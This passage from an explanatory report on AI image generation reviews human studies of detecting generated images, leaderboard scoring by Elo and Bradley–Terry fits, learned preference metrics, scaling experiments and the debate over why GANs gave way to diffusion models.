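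Participants did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes. Yet they identified GAN faces, made with the oldest technology in the game, less than half the time. They also identified inpaintings, photographs in which a program has replaced one object or area, less than half the time. Roca and colleagues suggest that the GAN faces look like amateur snapshots because the GANs were trained on such pictures, whereas the best-known diffusion models tend to produce images with a polished studio look. They warn against ranking the generators on these results because they had not matched the difficulty of the images.

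### Portraits and other images from newer generators

Many viewers could still spot portraits from the leading systems of 2025. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 between August 2025 and January 2026. Each judged 20 portraits drawn from a pool of 70 real photographs, 70 from ChatGPT's GPT-4o generator and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. They averaged 85.2 per cent, and half the participants scored at least 90 per cent.

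The real photographs came from the Flickr collection also used in the StyleGAN2 experiments, so easier photographs are unlikely to be the main reason for the high scores. A reanalysis, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), found that people correctly classified 85.7 per cent of the real portraits, 80.4 per cent of GPT-4o's and 88.9 per cent of Imagen 3's. The GPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits therefore passed as real about 20 and 11 per cent of the time, far less often than the screened StyleGAN2 faces from several years earlier.

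Among people using phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. People on computers scored 3.65 points higher on average, and their accuracy fell less with age. An average from young people on large screens may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate older people are on phones.

Other experiments from 2025 produced sharply different results. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) reports that participants in a study by Matthew Groh of Northwestern University and colleagues were right about five images in six, and did better when they looked for longer. But in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54 per cent. Pavão had deliberately put together 120 difficult cases, with carefully chosen Midjourney pictures, and people took 7.3 seconds per answer.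 In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that even knowing a face does not reliably protect viewers from being fooled.

The research group Epoch AI has compared older and newer generators. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that adults in the United States identified about 71 per cent of images from early Midjourney models, but only 54 per cent of those from models released since 2025. This direct comparison is better evidence of progress than a comparison between unrelated papers. But a detection rate of 54 per cent amounts to guessing only if people also label about 54 per cent of real photographs as generated. If they mislabelled just 20 per cent of the photographs, they would still be able to tell many of the images apart.

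### Training and practised eyes

Instruction helps, but usually not enough to make people reliable. Nightingale and Farid gave a separate group of 219 participants advice on how to recognise generated faces. The Decoder reports that this group scored 59 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for participants who received no advice.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants' accuracy rose from 42 to 56 per cent on generated images and from 78 to 82 per cent on real ones after they had studied a few examples. The training did not simply make them suspicious of everything, since they would then have rejected more real images.

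*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested analysts on 80 images each, in two phases of 40. The images ranged from portraits to candid group shots. The researchers paired real and generated images that fitted the same written description, so that the subject of an image would not reveal whether it was real. The analysts became better at telling the two kinds apart with training.

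Experience without feedback seems to help less. *Human vs. AI* (2024) describes two earlier studies that found no statistically significant benefit from previous experience with generated content. Average accuracy was 49 per cent in one and 61 per cent in the other. On the Astral Codex Ten test, professional artists scored 66 per cent, and artists who also hated AI art scored 68. Five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right, which someone guessing at random would do about once in 20 trillion attempts. Some of them may have recognised the paintings or seen the answers, which Alexander had promised to put in the comments under the test, but a few people are probably much better than the rest at telling generated images from real ones.

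### How long the giveaways lasted

GAN faces had characteristic faults, including distorted backgrounds and stray extra faces. They also shared a subtler feature, an eye alignment inherited from their training photographs, which is easier to notice across a set of pictures than in a single one. Farid developed a detection technique based on this alignment.

Malformed hands became the best-known sign of a generated image in the diffusion period. Mollick's otter had too many fingers at the end of 2022, and Alexander was still rejecting pictures with misshapen hands in the autumn of 2024. By July 2026, an expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws had largely disappeared. Hands were a useful clue for at least two years, though the absence of faults never proved that a picture was real.

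Clues based on general appearance have lasted longer. Among the phone users in the study by Kim and Kim, those who paid attention to texture scored 4 points higher than similar people who did not. The difference was 2.4 points for those who looked for a painting-like quality and 1.9 for those who relied on intuition, while the other common cues had no reliable connection with accuracy. Confident people also did better in this study, whereas Miller and colleagues found the reverse with StyleGAN2 faces, possibly because odd texture is a valid sign of a generated portrait, while a familiar look had misled people judging the StyleGAN2 faces.

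An artist who tried an early version of Alexander's test looked for details that made no sense. In a picture of a ruined gate, the ornaments did not resemble anything, and one column had a doorway with no counterpart on the other side. She said human artists tend to leave a detail vague when they have not worked it out.

The same clues lead people to reject real pictures. In the Microsoft game, the three images that players got wrong most often were all real. Only 12.6 per cent of answers were right for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan that had unusual light and helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter. On Alexander's test, 60 per cent of people attributed an 1827 painting by Ingres to AI. The Greek lettering on the temple in the painting looks like gibberish to someone who expects English.

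### Why the results do not form one curve

The table presents results from several experiments in a comparable form. The closer the values in the last two columns are, the less well people could tell generated images from real ones.

| Experiment | Generated images | Generated judged real | Real judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton and colleagues, 2015 | Tiny GAN pictures of objects | 40% | Over 90% |
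| Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | Large StyleGAN faces, random output | 28% | 73% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2023 | White StyleGAN2 faces, screened | 66% | 51% |
| *Seeing is not always believing*, 2023 | Various subjects | 44% | 67% |
| Roca and colleagues, August 2024 | Various subjects, mostly diffusion | 37% | 59% |
| *Bridging the Gap*, 2025 | Everyday scenes | 42% | 80% |
| *Bridging the Gap*, 2025 | Special scenes | 60% | 79% |
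| Kim and Kim, 2025–26 | GPT-4o portraits | 20% | 86% |

Fooling rates rose and fell between 20 and 66 per cent across the studies, and they do not track progress in the technology. The choice of images alone can change a result greatly. Participants were 54 per cent accurate on Pavão's chosen images and 83 per cent accurate in Groh's study the same year. Subject matter also affects results, since changing from everyday to special scenes raised the fooling rate by 18 points within one study. People given two seconds, or hurrying through a quiz, miss faults that they would find with more time, and those given feedback learn to recognise a particular generator's typical patterns. Participants in 2025 had also probably seen many generated pictures, whereas few people had in 2015.

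Most early work on whether people can tell generated images from real ones studied faces, according to *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), and this focus has shaped the popular conclusion that people cannot. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found only nine earlier studies that measured how accurately people detect photorealistic generated faces. Many of these reported results near chance with untrained viewers, but results for screened GAN portraits may not apply to street scenes or to portraits from ChatGPT.

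### Which images passed, and when

In 2016, people accepted generated handwritten digits as real almost as often as real ones. In 2019, people accepted generated thumbnail faces about as often as real ones, but still identified 98 per cent of BigGAN's baseball players as fake. By 2022, people also accepted large generated portraits about as often as real ones, provided that someone had removed those with obvious faults.

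Generated images of general scenes took longer to pass as real. In 2023 and 2024, people were right a little over 60 per cent of the time, both with mixed photographs and with paintings chosen for their quality. By 2025, accuracy had fallen to 54 per cent for carefully selected Midjourney pictures, which is close to chance. The evidence does not support a single date when generated images of all subjects began to pass as real.

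The subjects that people most often mistook for real also changed with the technology. Specialised GANs made convincing faces years before any system made convincing scenes. With the general-purpose generators of 2024, people mistook landscapes for real more often than portraits, and in the winter of 2025–26 most people could still recognise a portrait by GPT-4o or Imagen 3 as generated.

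## Votes between pairs of images

A visitor to the website Arena types a prompt, or picks a ready-made one, and votes for the better of two pictures made by unnamed generators. Arena uses many such votes to rank the generators. The method comes from the site's older leaderboard for chatbots, which had gathered more than 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena*.

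Pairwise voting needs no reference photographs and no detector trained on particular objects, so it works for any prompt. A vote also combines realism, prompt-following and attractiveness, weighted by how much the voter cares about each.

Other groups soon built similar leaderboards for images. *GenAI Arena* (2024) reports more than 6,000 votes between February and June 2024, divided among image generation, image editing and video. The testing company Artificial Analysis started its own leaderboard the same year with over 45,000 votes, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. At first, voters on this leaderboard were given a prompt and chose the picture that reflected it better.

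Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that remove vague prompts, votes cast when a model's identity has leaked, and votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

### How votes become points

The boards report Elo scores, named after a rating system for chess players. The gap between two scores stands for an expected share of wins:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

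Here *R*_A and *R*_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean 50 per cent each. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time, 200 points means 76 per cent and 400 points means 91 per cent.

In chess, a player's rating moves a little after every game, by more if the result was a surprise. That suits people, whose skill changes. A finished generator's skill does not change, and with game-by-game updates its score would depend on the order in which the votes happened to arrive. Arena therefore fits all the votes together with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, *s*:

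*P*(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

A generator of strength 4 beats one of strength 1 in four out of five votes on average. The fitting program searches for the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable. Converting each strength *s* to a rating *R* = 400 log₁₀ *s* turns the formula for the chance of winning into the Elo formula, and a strength ratio of 4 becomes a lead of 241 points.

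Adding 300 points to every score would not change the predictions, so each board has to set its zero point by convention. On 29 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed the generator FLUX.2 [dev] at exactly 1,000 with no margin of error, apparently as the fixed reference point. Comparing scores from different years can therefore be misleading. *Image Generators in the Arena* reported that Midjourney v6 led the company's early board with 1,176 points, having won 71 per cent of its matches. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had almost the same score, 1,171, but Midjourney v6 had by then fallen to 874 and ranked 115th. The formula gives GPT Image 2 an 85 per cent chance of beating it.

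A new generator can also change the gap between two existing ones. Suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time, which puts it 241 points ahead. Then C joins, and A and B each beat it 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit all three results, because A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C imply that A should beat C 94 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the model's best fit puts A only 169 points ahead of B. A's lead has shrunk by 72 points, though neither generator has changed and nobody has cast a new vote between them.

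The rating model's assumption fails when one generator is better at portraits and another at posters. Ratings then depend on the mix of matches, and *GenAI Arena* warns that an imbalance between easy and hard games can bias Elo scores.

### GPT Image 2 on two boards

In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led Arena's image leaderboard with a score of 1,248, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image at 1,237, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). With a gap that small, GPT Image 1.5 would be expected to win about 52 per cent of votes between the two. The two companies had been trading first place by small margins, while Arena described the other models as clustered below 1,200.

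OpenAI released GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, on 21 April. Arena (2026) announced the same day that the model had scored 1,512 and led Google's Nano Banana 2 with web search by 242 points, the largest lead the site had recorded. A lead of that size means winning about 80 per cent of votes between the two models.

Two months later, on 21 June, Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1,339 after 11,488 comparisons. GPT Image 1.5 and a newcomer, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, shared second place at 1,265. A 74-point lead means winning about 60 per cent of comparisons against either model. GPT Image 2 also led the other board, where it beat the runner-up four times in five.

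The choice of runner-up explains very little of this, since Nano Banana 2 was also on the Artificial Analysis board, 84 points behind, though apparently without web search. Chance explains little either, because the margins of error on both boards are usually around 5 to 10 points. Gaps are also not always larger on Arena. GPT Image 1.5 led FLUX.2 [max] by 79 points on Arena in February and by 84 on Artificial Analysis in September.

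Timing may be part of the answer. Arena published its figure on release day, so most of the votes must have come from anonymous testing before the launch. On 5 May it revised the score to reflect its full user base, but the log entry doesn't include the new number. The score of 1,512 therefore dates from the launch, and the lead may have shrunk within two weeks.

The mix of prompts probably explains more of the lead. OpenAI had worked on text, charts and diagrams, and GPT Image 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor on GenOlympiad's prompts that ask for writing. A model might, for instance, beat a rival 95 per cent of the time when the prompt asks for writing and 65 per cent of the time otherwise. If half the prompts ask for writing, it wins 80 per cent overall and leads by about 240 points. If only a tenth do, it wins 68 per cent and leads by about 130. GPT Image 2's lead on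 Arena also varied by task, at 125 points for editing a single picture and 90 for combining several.

The voters may differ as well. Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* combines votes from a panel recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, with public votes cast before 2026. Paid panellists judging somebody else's prompt may care less about small errors than a designer who needs a usable poster. Artificial Analysis described its text-to-image votes in June only as blind user votes, but something about that board changed over the summer:

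| Generator | 21 June 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1,339 | 1,171 | −168 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,265 | 1,105 | −160 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,255 | 1,124 | −131 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1,265 | 1,020 | −245 |
| ERNIE Image | 1,167 | 913 | −254 |

Over three months, HiDream's model fell from a tie for second place to 28th, and the gap between Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2 narrowed from 84 points to 47. A new zero point alone would not explain these changes, because it would have lowered every score by the same amount. A different mix of voters, prompts or matches could explain them. Since gaps between the same generators can change this much on the same board, a lead on any board should be reported with its date.

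### Leap or step

Willison reported that Sam Altman, whose company sells the models, compared the improvement from GPT Image 1 to GPT Image 2 with the move from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Votes can't test that comparison, but they can measure the improvement in images. On Artificial Analysis's September scale, GPT Image 2 was 161 points above GPT Image 1, so voters would prefer it about 72 per cent of the time.

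The same board includes OpenAI's generators back to 2022, all scored on one scale on one day. The dates are the board's own.

| Generator | Released | Score, 29 September 2026 | Points gained per month since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | September 2022 | 542 | – |
| DALL·E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | 19.5 |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1,010 | 12.3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 2025 | 1,105 | 11.9 |
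| GPT Image 2 | April 2026 | 1,171 | 16.5 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 1,195 | 4.8 |

The first rate drops to about 14 points a month if counted from April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. GPT Image 2 then looks like a moderate acceleration in a fairly steady climb. On Arena, however, GPT Image 2's launch score was 264 points above GPT Image 1.5's February score, or 66 points for each of the four months between the two releases. GPT Image 2 was therefore a capability jump on Arena, where the leaders had been nearly level for months, but hardly one on Artificial Analysis.

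Leaderboards differ less in how they order models than in the score gaps they show between them. On 9 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released Images 2.5, its two new models, Sunburst and Flare, ranked first and second on Arena, followed by GPT Image 2 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI raises its own bar with ChatGPT Images 2.5*. Sunburst and Flare had only about 3,000 votes each, against 78,731 for GPT Image 2, and Arena marked their scores as preliminary. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis had the same top three, at 1,195, 1,189 and 1,171, followed by Grok Imagine Image 2.0 at 1,153 and MAI-Image-2.6 at 1,148. EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reported that models from the GPT Image 2 series also ranked near the top of a third board, Design Arena, in November.

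The size of the improvement also differed between leaderboards for Microsoft's model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 points over version 2.5 on Arena, equivalent to an expected win rate of 61 per cent against the older version. On Artificial Analysis, the gain was 45 points, or a win rate of 56 per cent.

The rest of the field kept improving too. In the last full week of November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image board with a score of 1,296, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary in Chinese. That score put it eleventh, though it would have been comfortably first in February.

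### What voters don't see

IT之家 notes in its summary that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. This is a strength for measuring which generator people would choose for their own requests. People come to Arena wanting logos, birthday cards and jokes, which no test made of COCO captions covers.

A vote for one image over another doesn't mean that either is good. DALL·E 3 leads DALL·E 2 by 234 points, and GPT Image 1 leads DALL·E 3 by the same margin, but these leads don't show what improved at each step or how often any of the three models drew what people wanted. Once two generators both satisfy nearly every request, votes between them mostly reflect which style people prefer.

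Voters can hardly judge a generator's variety, because each vote compares only one picture from each generator. The votes don't measure value for money either. According to Artificial Analysis, a thousand pictures cost $210.70 from Sunburst and $38.90 from MAI-Image-2.6. Sunburst's 47-point lead in the ratings means that voters would prefer its picture 57 per cent of the time.

### Scores trained on people's choices

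Votes take time to collect, so researchers have trained networks to predict them. Scores from three of these networks, all from 2023, became common in papers. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 comparisons by hired annotators, and HPSv2 on nearly 800,000 choices. PickScore was trained on choices by users of a public web app, who typed prompts and chose between pairs of pictures, much as users do on Arena.

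Such a network takes a prompt and a picture and outputs a number, *f*. Training shows it pairs in which a person has made a choice, and a typical penalty is

penalty = −ln *σ*( *f*(chosen) − *f*(rejected) )

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a strength of e^*f* for each picture instead of one for each generator. If the chosen picture gets 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the network has given the person's choice a probability of 73 per cent and the penalty is 0.31. With the two numbers swapped, the penalty is 1.31.

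Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pick-a-Pic* that their PickScore metric predicted users' choices 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for human experts. The experts' low figure reflects how much votes depend on personal taste. When a set of generators and settings was ranked on COCO captions, PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the experts' ranking. FID's correlation was −0.90, which means it ranked them in almost the reverse order. People liked the vivid pictures that stronger guidance produces, but FID scored them worse because they looked less like COCO's photographs.

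*Guidance Matters* (2026) found that common learned preference scores are strongly biased towards high guidance. Turning up the guidance raised the scores even when it badly damaged the pictures with oversaturated colours and visible artefacts. To demonstrate the bias, the researchers designed a guidance method that raised the scores substantially but was of no use in practice. They then retested eight recently published methods in a way that allowed for the bias, and found that simply turning up ordinary guidance could compete with most of them.

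This is a serious problem for claims of small improvements, because a developer can raise these scores by changing one setting. It matters less for the sustained improvement since 2022, which also appears in people's direct votes.

### How papers report human ratings

Direct ratings are useful only if researchers explain how they collected them. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani and colleagues (2023) surveyed 37 recent papers on text-to-image generation. Many used only automatic scores. Others asked people to evaluate the images, but described the procedure too poorly for anyone to repeat it or judge its reliability.

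A preference result is hard to interpret if the paper leaves out details such as the number of votes. Suppose a paper reports that raters preferred its system 70 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points. If that came from 50 independent votes, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 57 to 83 per cent, or 50 to 270 Elo points. That range includes both the Artificial Analysis and the Arena figures for GPT Image 2. With 5,000 votes, the interval would narrow to about 69 to 71 per cent. A reader also needs to know who chose the prompts, whether anyone selected the pictures, what question the raters answered and how often they agreed.

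Otani and colleagues proposed a standard procedure in which people rate each picture by itself on a five-point scale, once for realism and once for how well it matches the prompt. These ratings can show that two pictures are both bad, which a vote between them cannot. In their trial, the automatic measures then in use did not match the human ratings.

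## Experiments on what caused the gains, and whether they were sudden

Comparing two finished generators seldom shows why one is better, because they usually differ in design, size, training data and computing power at once. Shirvani names algorithms, data and computing power as the drivers of progress but does not say how much each contributed. To measure that, researchers have to train generators that differ in only one respect. Such experiments are rare because they are expensive.

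### One design at four sizes

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest early test of the effect of model size. The team trained four sizes of Parti, Google's autoregressive generator, on the same mixture of data and with the same component for turning pictures into tokens. Each version generated 16 pictures per prompt, and one separate network picked the best. The steps in size were unequal, so the last column of the table converts the results to a common scale.

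| Parameters | FID on COCO | Fall in FID per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | – |
| 750 million | 10.71 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | 13% |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | 4% |

Yu and colleagues describe the step from 750 million to 3 billion parameters as a significant jump in quality. FID does not show a jump, since it improved less per doubling of parameters in that step than in the previous one.

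Legible writing appeared in the last step, from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, where FID changed least. The prompts included a kangaroo holding a sign that says "Welcome Friends!" and a green sign that says "Very Deep Learning". The 20-billion version wrote both phrases correctly, and the 3-billion version did not. Only the 20-billion version drew a convincing Porsche 356. The 3-billion version drew a clean-looking car that never existed, apparently a blend of several two-seaters from the 1960s.

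These are single pictures, but Yu and colleagues also had five people judge each pair of pictures from the two largest versions. The majority preferred the 20-billion version on 57 per cent of prompts for realism and 63 per cent for the match with the prompt, and its lead was especially clear on prompts that asked for writing. (The higher figures from the same study, 63 and 76 per cent, compare the 20-billion version with a program that simply fetched the closest training picture.)

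Size explains much less of the difference between Parti and the first DALL·E, which also predicted image tokens in sequence. DALL·E had 12 billion parameters and an FID of about 28, while the 750-million-parameter version of Parti, one sixteenth as large, had an FID of 10.71. Parti used guidance and a newer image tokenizer. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it also processed 3.7 billion images during training, compared with 1.5 billion for DALL·E. No experiment separates these causes, but together they outweighed the smaller model's large disadvantage in size.

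### Two routes to correct spelling

Image generators in 2022 were notorious for garbling the text in their pictures. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the problem to the text encoder, the network that processes the prompt. Most encoders receive a common word as a single number, which carries no information about its letters. Liu and colleagues first tested language models on spelling, without generating images. Even after extra training on the task, T5-XXL, the encoder in Imagen, spelled only 66 per cent of the most common English words correctly, while ByT5, which receives text byte by byte, spelled 98 per cent correctly.

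They then trained five image generators on the same pictures for the same number of steps, changing only the encoder. Each generator drew 2,000 signs, each with one word on it, and a text-recognition program read the results. Switching to an encoder with access to letters raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. The best accuracy on this test rose from 75 to 94 per cent for common words and from 47 to 83 per cent for rare ones. The new generators beat a version of Imagen that had trained 6.6 times as long.

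The pattern of mistakes supports the explanation. For at least a tenth of common words, generators with the older encoders misspelled the word in all four attempts, which suggests missing knowledge rather than chance. This never happened with ByT5. The two kinds of encoder also differ in other ways. For example, ByT5 learned from over 100 languages, but that would more likely hurt its English than help it.

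The change made the generator worse at following general prompts. People thought the generator with T5-XXL matched the request better 60 per cent of the time. Using T5-XXL together with a small ByT5 almost removed this disadvantage and kept most of the gain in spelling.

Spelling also improves with model size. PaLM, a language model that does not receive individual letters, spelled 62 to 84 per cent of English words correctly with 8 billion parameters, depending on how common the words were, and at least 99 per cent with 540 billion. Liu and colleagues put the threshold for reliable spelling above 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion version already spelled 97 to 99 per cent correctly. ByT5, which does receive letters, did nearly as well as that version with 300 million parameters. Parti's encoder, like PaLM, did not receive letters, but scaling up the model enabled its largest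 version to write short phrases. So in 2022 there were two known ways to get legible text in images, enlarging the model or giving its encoder letters, and the second took far fewer parameters.

### Scaling laws for pictures

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's training penalty, or loss, falls as the model gets larger or trains with more computing. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted one to pictures, video, captioned pictures and mathematics:

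*L*(*x*) = *L*_∞ + (*x*₀ / *x*)^α

Here *x* is the number of parameters or the amount of computing, and *x*₀ and α are constants fitted to the results. *L*_∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because pictures are not fully predictable. For pictures generated from captions, α was 0.16 for parameters, so a model ten times as large has 31 per cent less removable loss (10^−0.16 ≈ 0.69). The measured losses lay close to the curve throughout, with no sudden jumps. The pictures were at most 64 pixels wide, but OpenAI announced DALL·E about ten weeks later, and four people worked on both DALL·E and the scaling laws.

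Good evidence for diffusion models came later. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained six text-to-image diffusion models with between 60 million and 2 billion parameters, varying the amount of compute a thousandfold. They tuned the guidance separately for each model and measure because a fixed setting would have ranked the models wrongly. Loss, FID, KID (a close relative of FID) and CLIPScore all improved along smooth curves.

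How quickly image generators appear to improve with more computing depends on the measure. In one set of fits for diffusion models, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 3 per cent and KID by about 22 per cent. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) fits almost the same slow decline in loss for other diffusion models. The measures differ more in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), which presents a generator that predicts a picture at one scale after another. Ten times as much computing lowers its loss by about 26 per cent, but lowers the share of image tokens it gets wrong by only 1.5 per cent.

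Chickering and colleagues found that a diffusion model uses computing most efficiently when it trains on about 200 image tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the usual rule for language models. Too little data did serious damage, so a laboratory that only enlarged its network would have wasted much of its money. Twice the ideal amount of data raised the loss by less than half a per cent. For the best FID, data should grow faster than the model. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about generators that predict pixels one by one.

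Scaling laws describe one design with everything else held fixed, so they can't rule out a sudden gain from a new design. They also describe averages over a huge number of predictions, and a smooth average doesn't show when a specific ability, such as drawing a legible shop sign, will first appear.

### Gwern's case that DALL·E 2's faults would yield

The independent writer Gwern argued in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, while DALL·E 2 was still new, that its best-known faults needed no scientific breakthrough. The argument starts from a general premise, that no scaling curve for image generation had yet flattened out, so developers could spend ten times as much computing without wasting it. It then takes the faults in turn:

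1. DALL·E 2 drew anime and realistic faces badly because of choices OpenAI had made. Other generators drew them well.
2. Writing could not be intrinsically hard, because the first DALL·E and some much smaller generators did it better. The likely culprits were the CLIP embedding through which DALL·E 2 drew, the coding of words as single tokens, and a shortage of training pictures with text. Each had a known remedy.
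3. In complex scenes, DALL·E 2 drew the objects well but arranged them wrongly. CLIP squeezes the whole request into a list of fixed length and learned little about relations, so a proper language model should do better.

The second point has held up best. Experiments by Liu and colleagues confirmed the suspicion about tokens within months, and Parti showed that size helped too. In a 2023 update, Gwern described it as near-consensus that writing text in images was simply a matter of scale. That goes too far, because changing the encoder achieved a lot without any increase in scale. According to a later update, several generators could write long passages accurately by mid-2026.

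Gwern called complex scenes the easy case, which was too optimistic. Imagen replaced CLIP's encoder with a large language model in May 2022, and simple arrangements became reliable over the next three years. But crowded or unusual arrangements still caused trouble in 2025, as did exact geometry in late 2026. The argument's general premise also had little evidence behind it when Gwern wrote, since the essay mentions only one scaling law for diffusion, an old one that bent slightly. The Abra experiments have since supported the premise. The argument is still hard to test as a prediction, because "known techniques" covers better encoders, better data and more computing, so almost any later success would count in its favour.

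### Were GANs beaten or abandoned?

Kang and colleagues wrote that diffusion and autoregressive models replaced GANs as the standard for large generators "overnight". The usual explanation is that GANs were unstable and did not scale. Gwern disputed this in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, on these grounds:

1. Nobody had measured a scaling law for GANs, and the laws for their rivals were modest, so there was no proof that GANs scaled worse.
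2. The usual evidence of instability came from old, small models and small datasets.
3. On larger data the problem seemed to go away. BigGAN had trained stably on about 300 million photographs. Tensorfork, an informal group to which Gwern belonged, trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on a jumble of some 110 million images, and neither broke down.
4. Gwern asked researchers for examples of large GANs that had failed, and received none. Andrew Brock, BigGAN's lead author, said that he had moved on because his interests had changed.

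Gwern concluded that GANs had lost through changes of fashion and personnel, and deserved another try.

The third and fourth points are weaker than they seem. Tensorfork's StyleGAN2 pictures were mostly suggestive blobs, and a software bug spoiled its BigGAN pictures, so the runs show that training can be stable but not that it produces good pictures. Researchers rarely publish failed runs, and an appeal on social media would miss most of them.

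A better test came a few months later with GigaGAN. Kang and colleagues first gave StyleGAN2 the ability to take prompts, then simply enlarged it from 28 to 159 million parameters. Its FID got worse, from 29.9 to 34.1. Adding attention layers in the ordinary way often made training collapse. They had to redesign the generator and the discriminator piece by piece. For example, they had the discriminator judge each image at several sizes, because the layers responsible for the image's overall structure had stopped contributing. The final version had a billion parameters.

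| | GigaGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.0 billion | 0.9 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Pictures seen in training | 0.98 billion | 3.16 billion | 5.63 billion |
| FID on COCO | 9.09 | 9.62 | 10.39 |
| Seconds per picture | 0.13 | 2.9 | – |
| Training, in days on one A100 card | 4,783 | 6,250 | – |

Kang and colleagues warned against taking the FID column at face value. GigaGAN's pictures were less realistic than DALL·E 2's and matched the prompts less well. But GigaGAN had less than a fifth of DALL·E 2's parameters and processed about a sixth as many pictures during training, so the comparison doesn't show what a GAN could do with equal resources.

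In *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025), Hyun, Lee and Heo ran the experiment that Gwern had noted was missing. They trained one GAN design at four sizes on ImageNet. With identical settings, the larger versions often failed to train because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The same rate changes the output more in a wider network, which upsets the balance between generator and discriminator. Halving the rate whenever the width doubled solved the problem, and larger versions then consistently scored better. The largest reached an FID of 2.18 in a single pass. DiT-XL/2, the diffusion model from *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), needed 500 passes to score 2.27, though newer diffusion models with as many passes had reached 1.35.

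GANs can scale, as Gwern maintained, but making them larger did not cure their instability. Both teams needed specific fixes, and both found that the early layers of large generators had become inactive. Diffusion models needed much less of this work. As Hyun and colleagues point out, DiT used the same settings at every size. Diffusion models also had guidance and covered varied data better. A laboratory planning a run of thousands of card-days had good reason to choose the method that was likely to work the first time, even though it generated images more slowly. It is therefore fair to say that researchers abandoned GANs, but they had better reasons than fashion. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) still says that the scalability of GANs has often lagged behind, though it presents a GAN that competes with other fast generators.

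### How steady gains can look sudden

Suppose someone asks for a café menu with ten prices, and the picture is useless unless all ten are right. If each price is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, all ten are right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Each price is right | The whole menu is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 97.5% | 78% |
| 99% | 90% |

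The error rate halves with each row from 60 to 97.5 per cent, which is steady progress by most standards, but the improvement would look sudden to a café owner who needs a usable menu. The first two generators almost never produce one, and many people would give up on the second after a few tries. After two more halvings of the error rate, most menus are usable.

The same arithmetic may explain Parti's ability to write text in images. "Welcome Friends" has 14 letters. If mistakes were independent, a generator with 90 per cent accuracy per letter would write it correctly 23 per cent of the time, and one with 99 per cent accuracy would do so 87 per cent of the time. But some generators misspelled certain words in every attempt, which shows that mistakes are not independent, so the true curve is probably less steep. Yu and colleagues did not publish accuracy per letter, so this explanation is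 plausible but unconfirmed.

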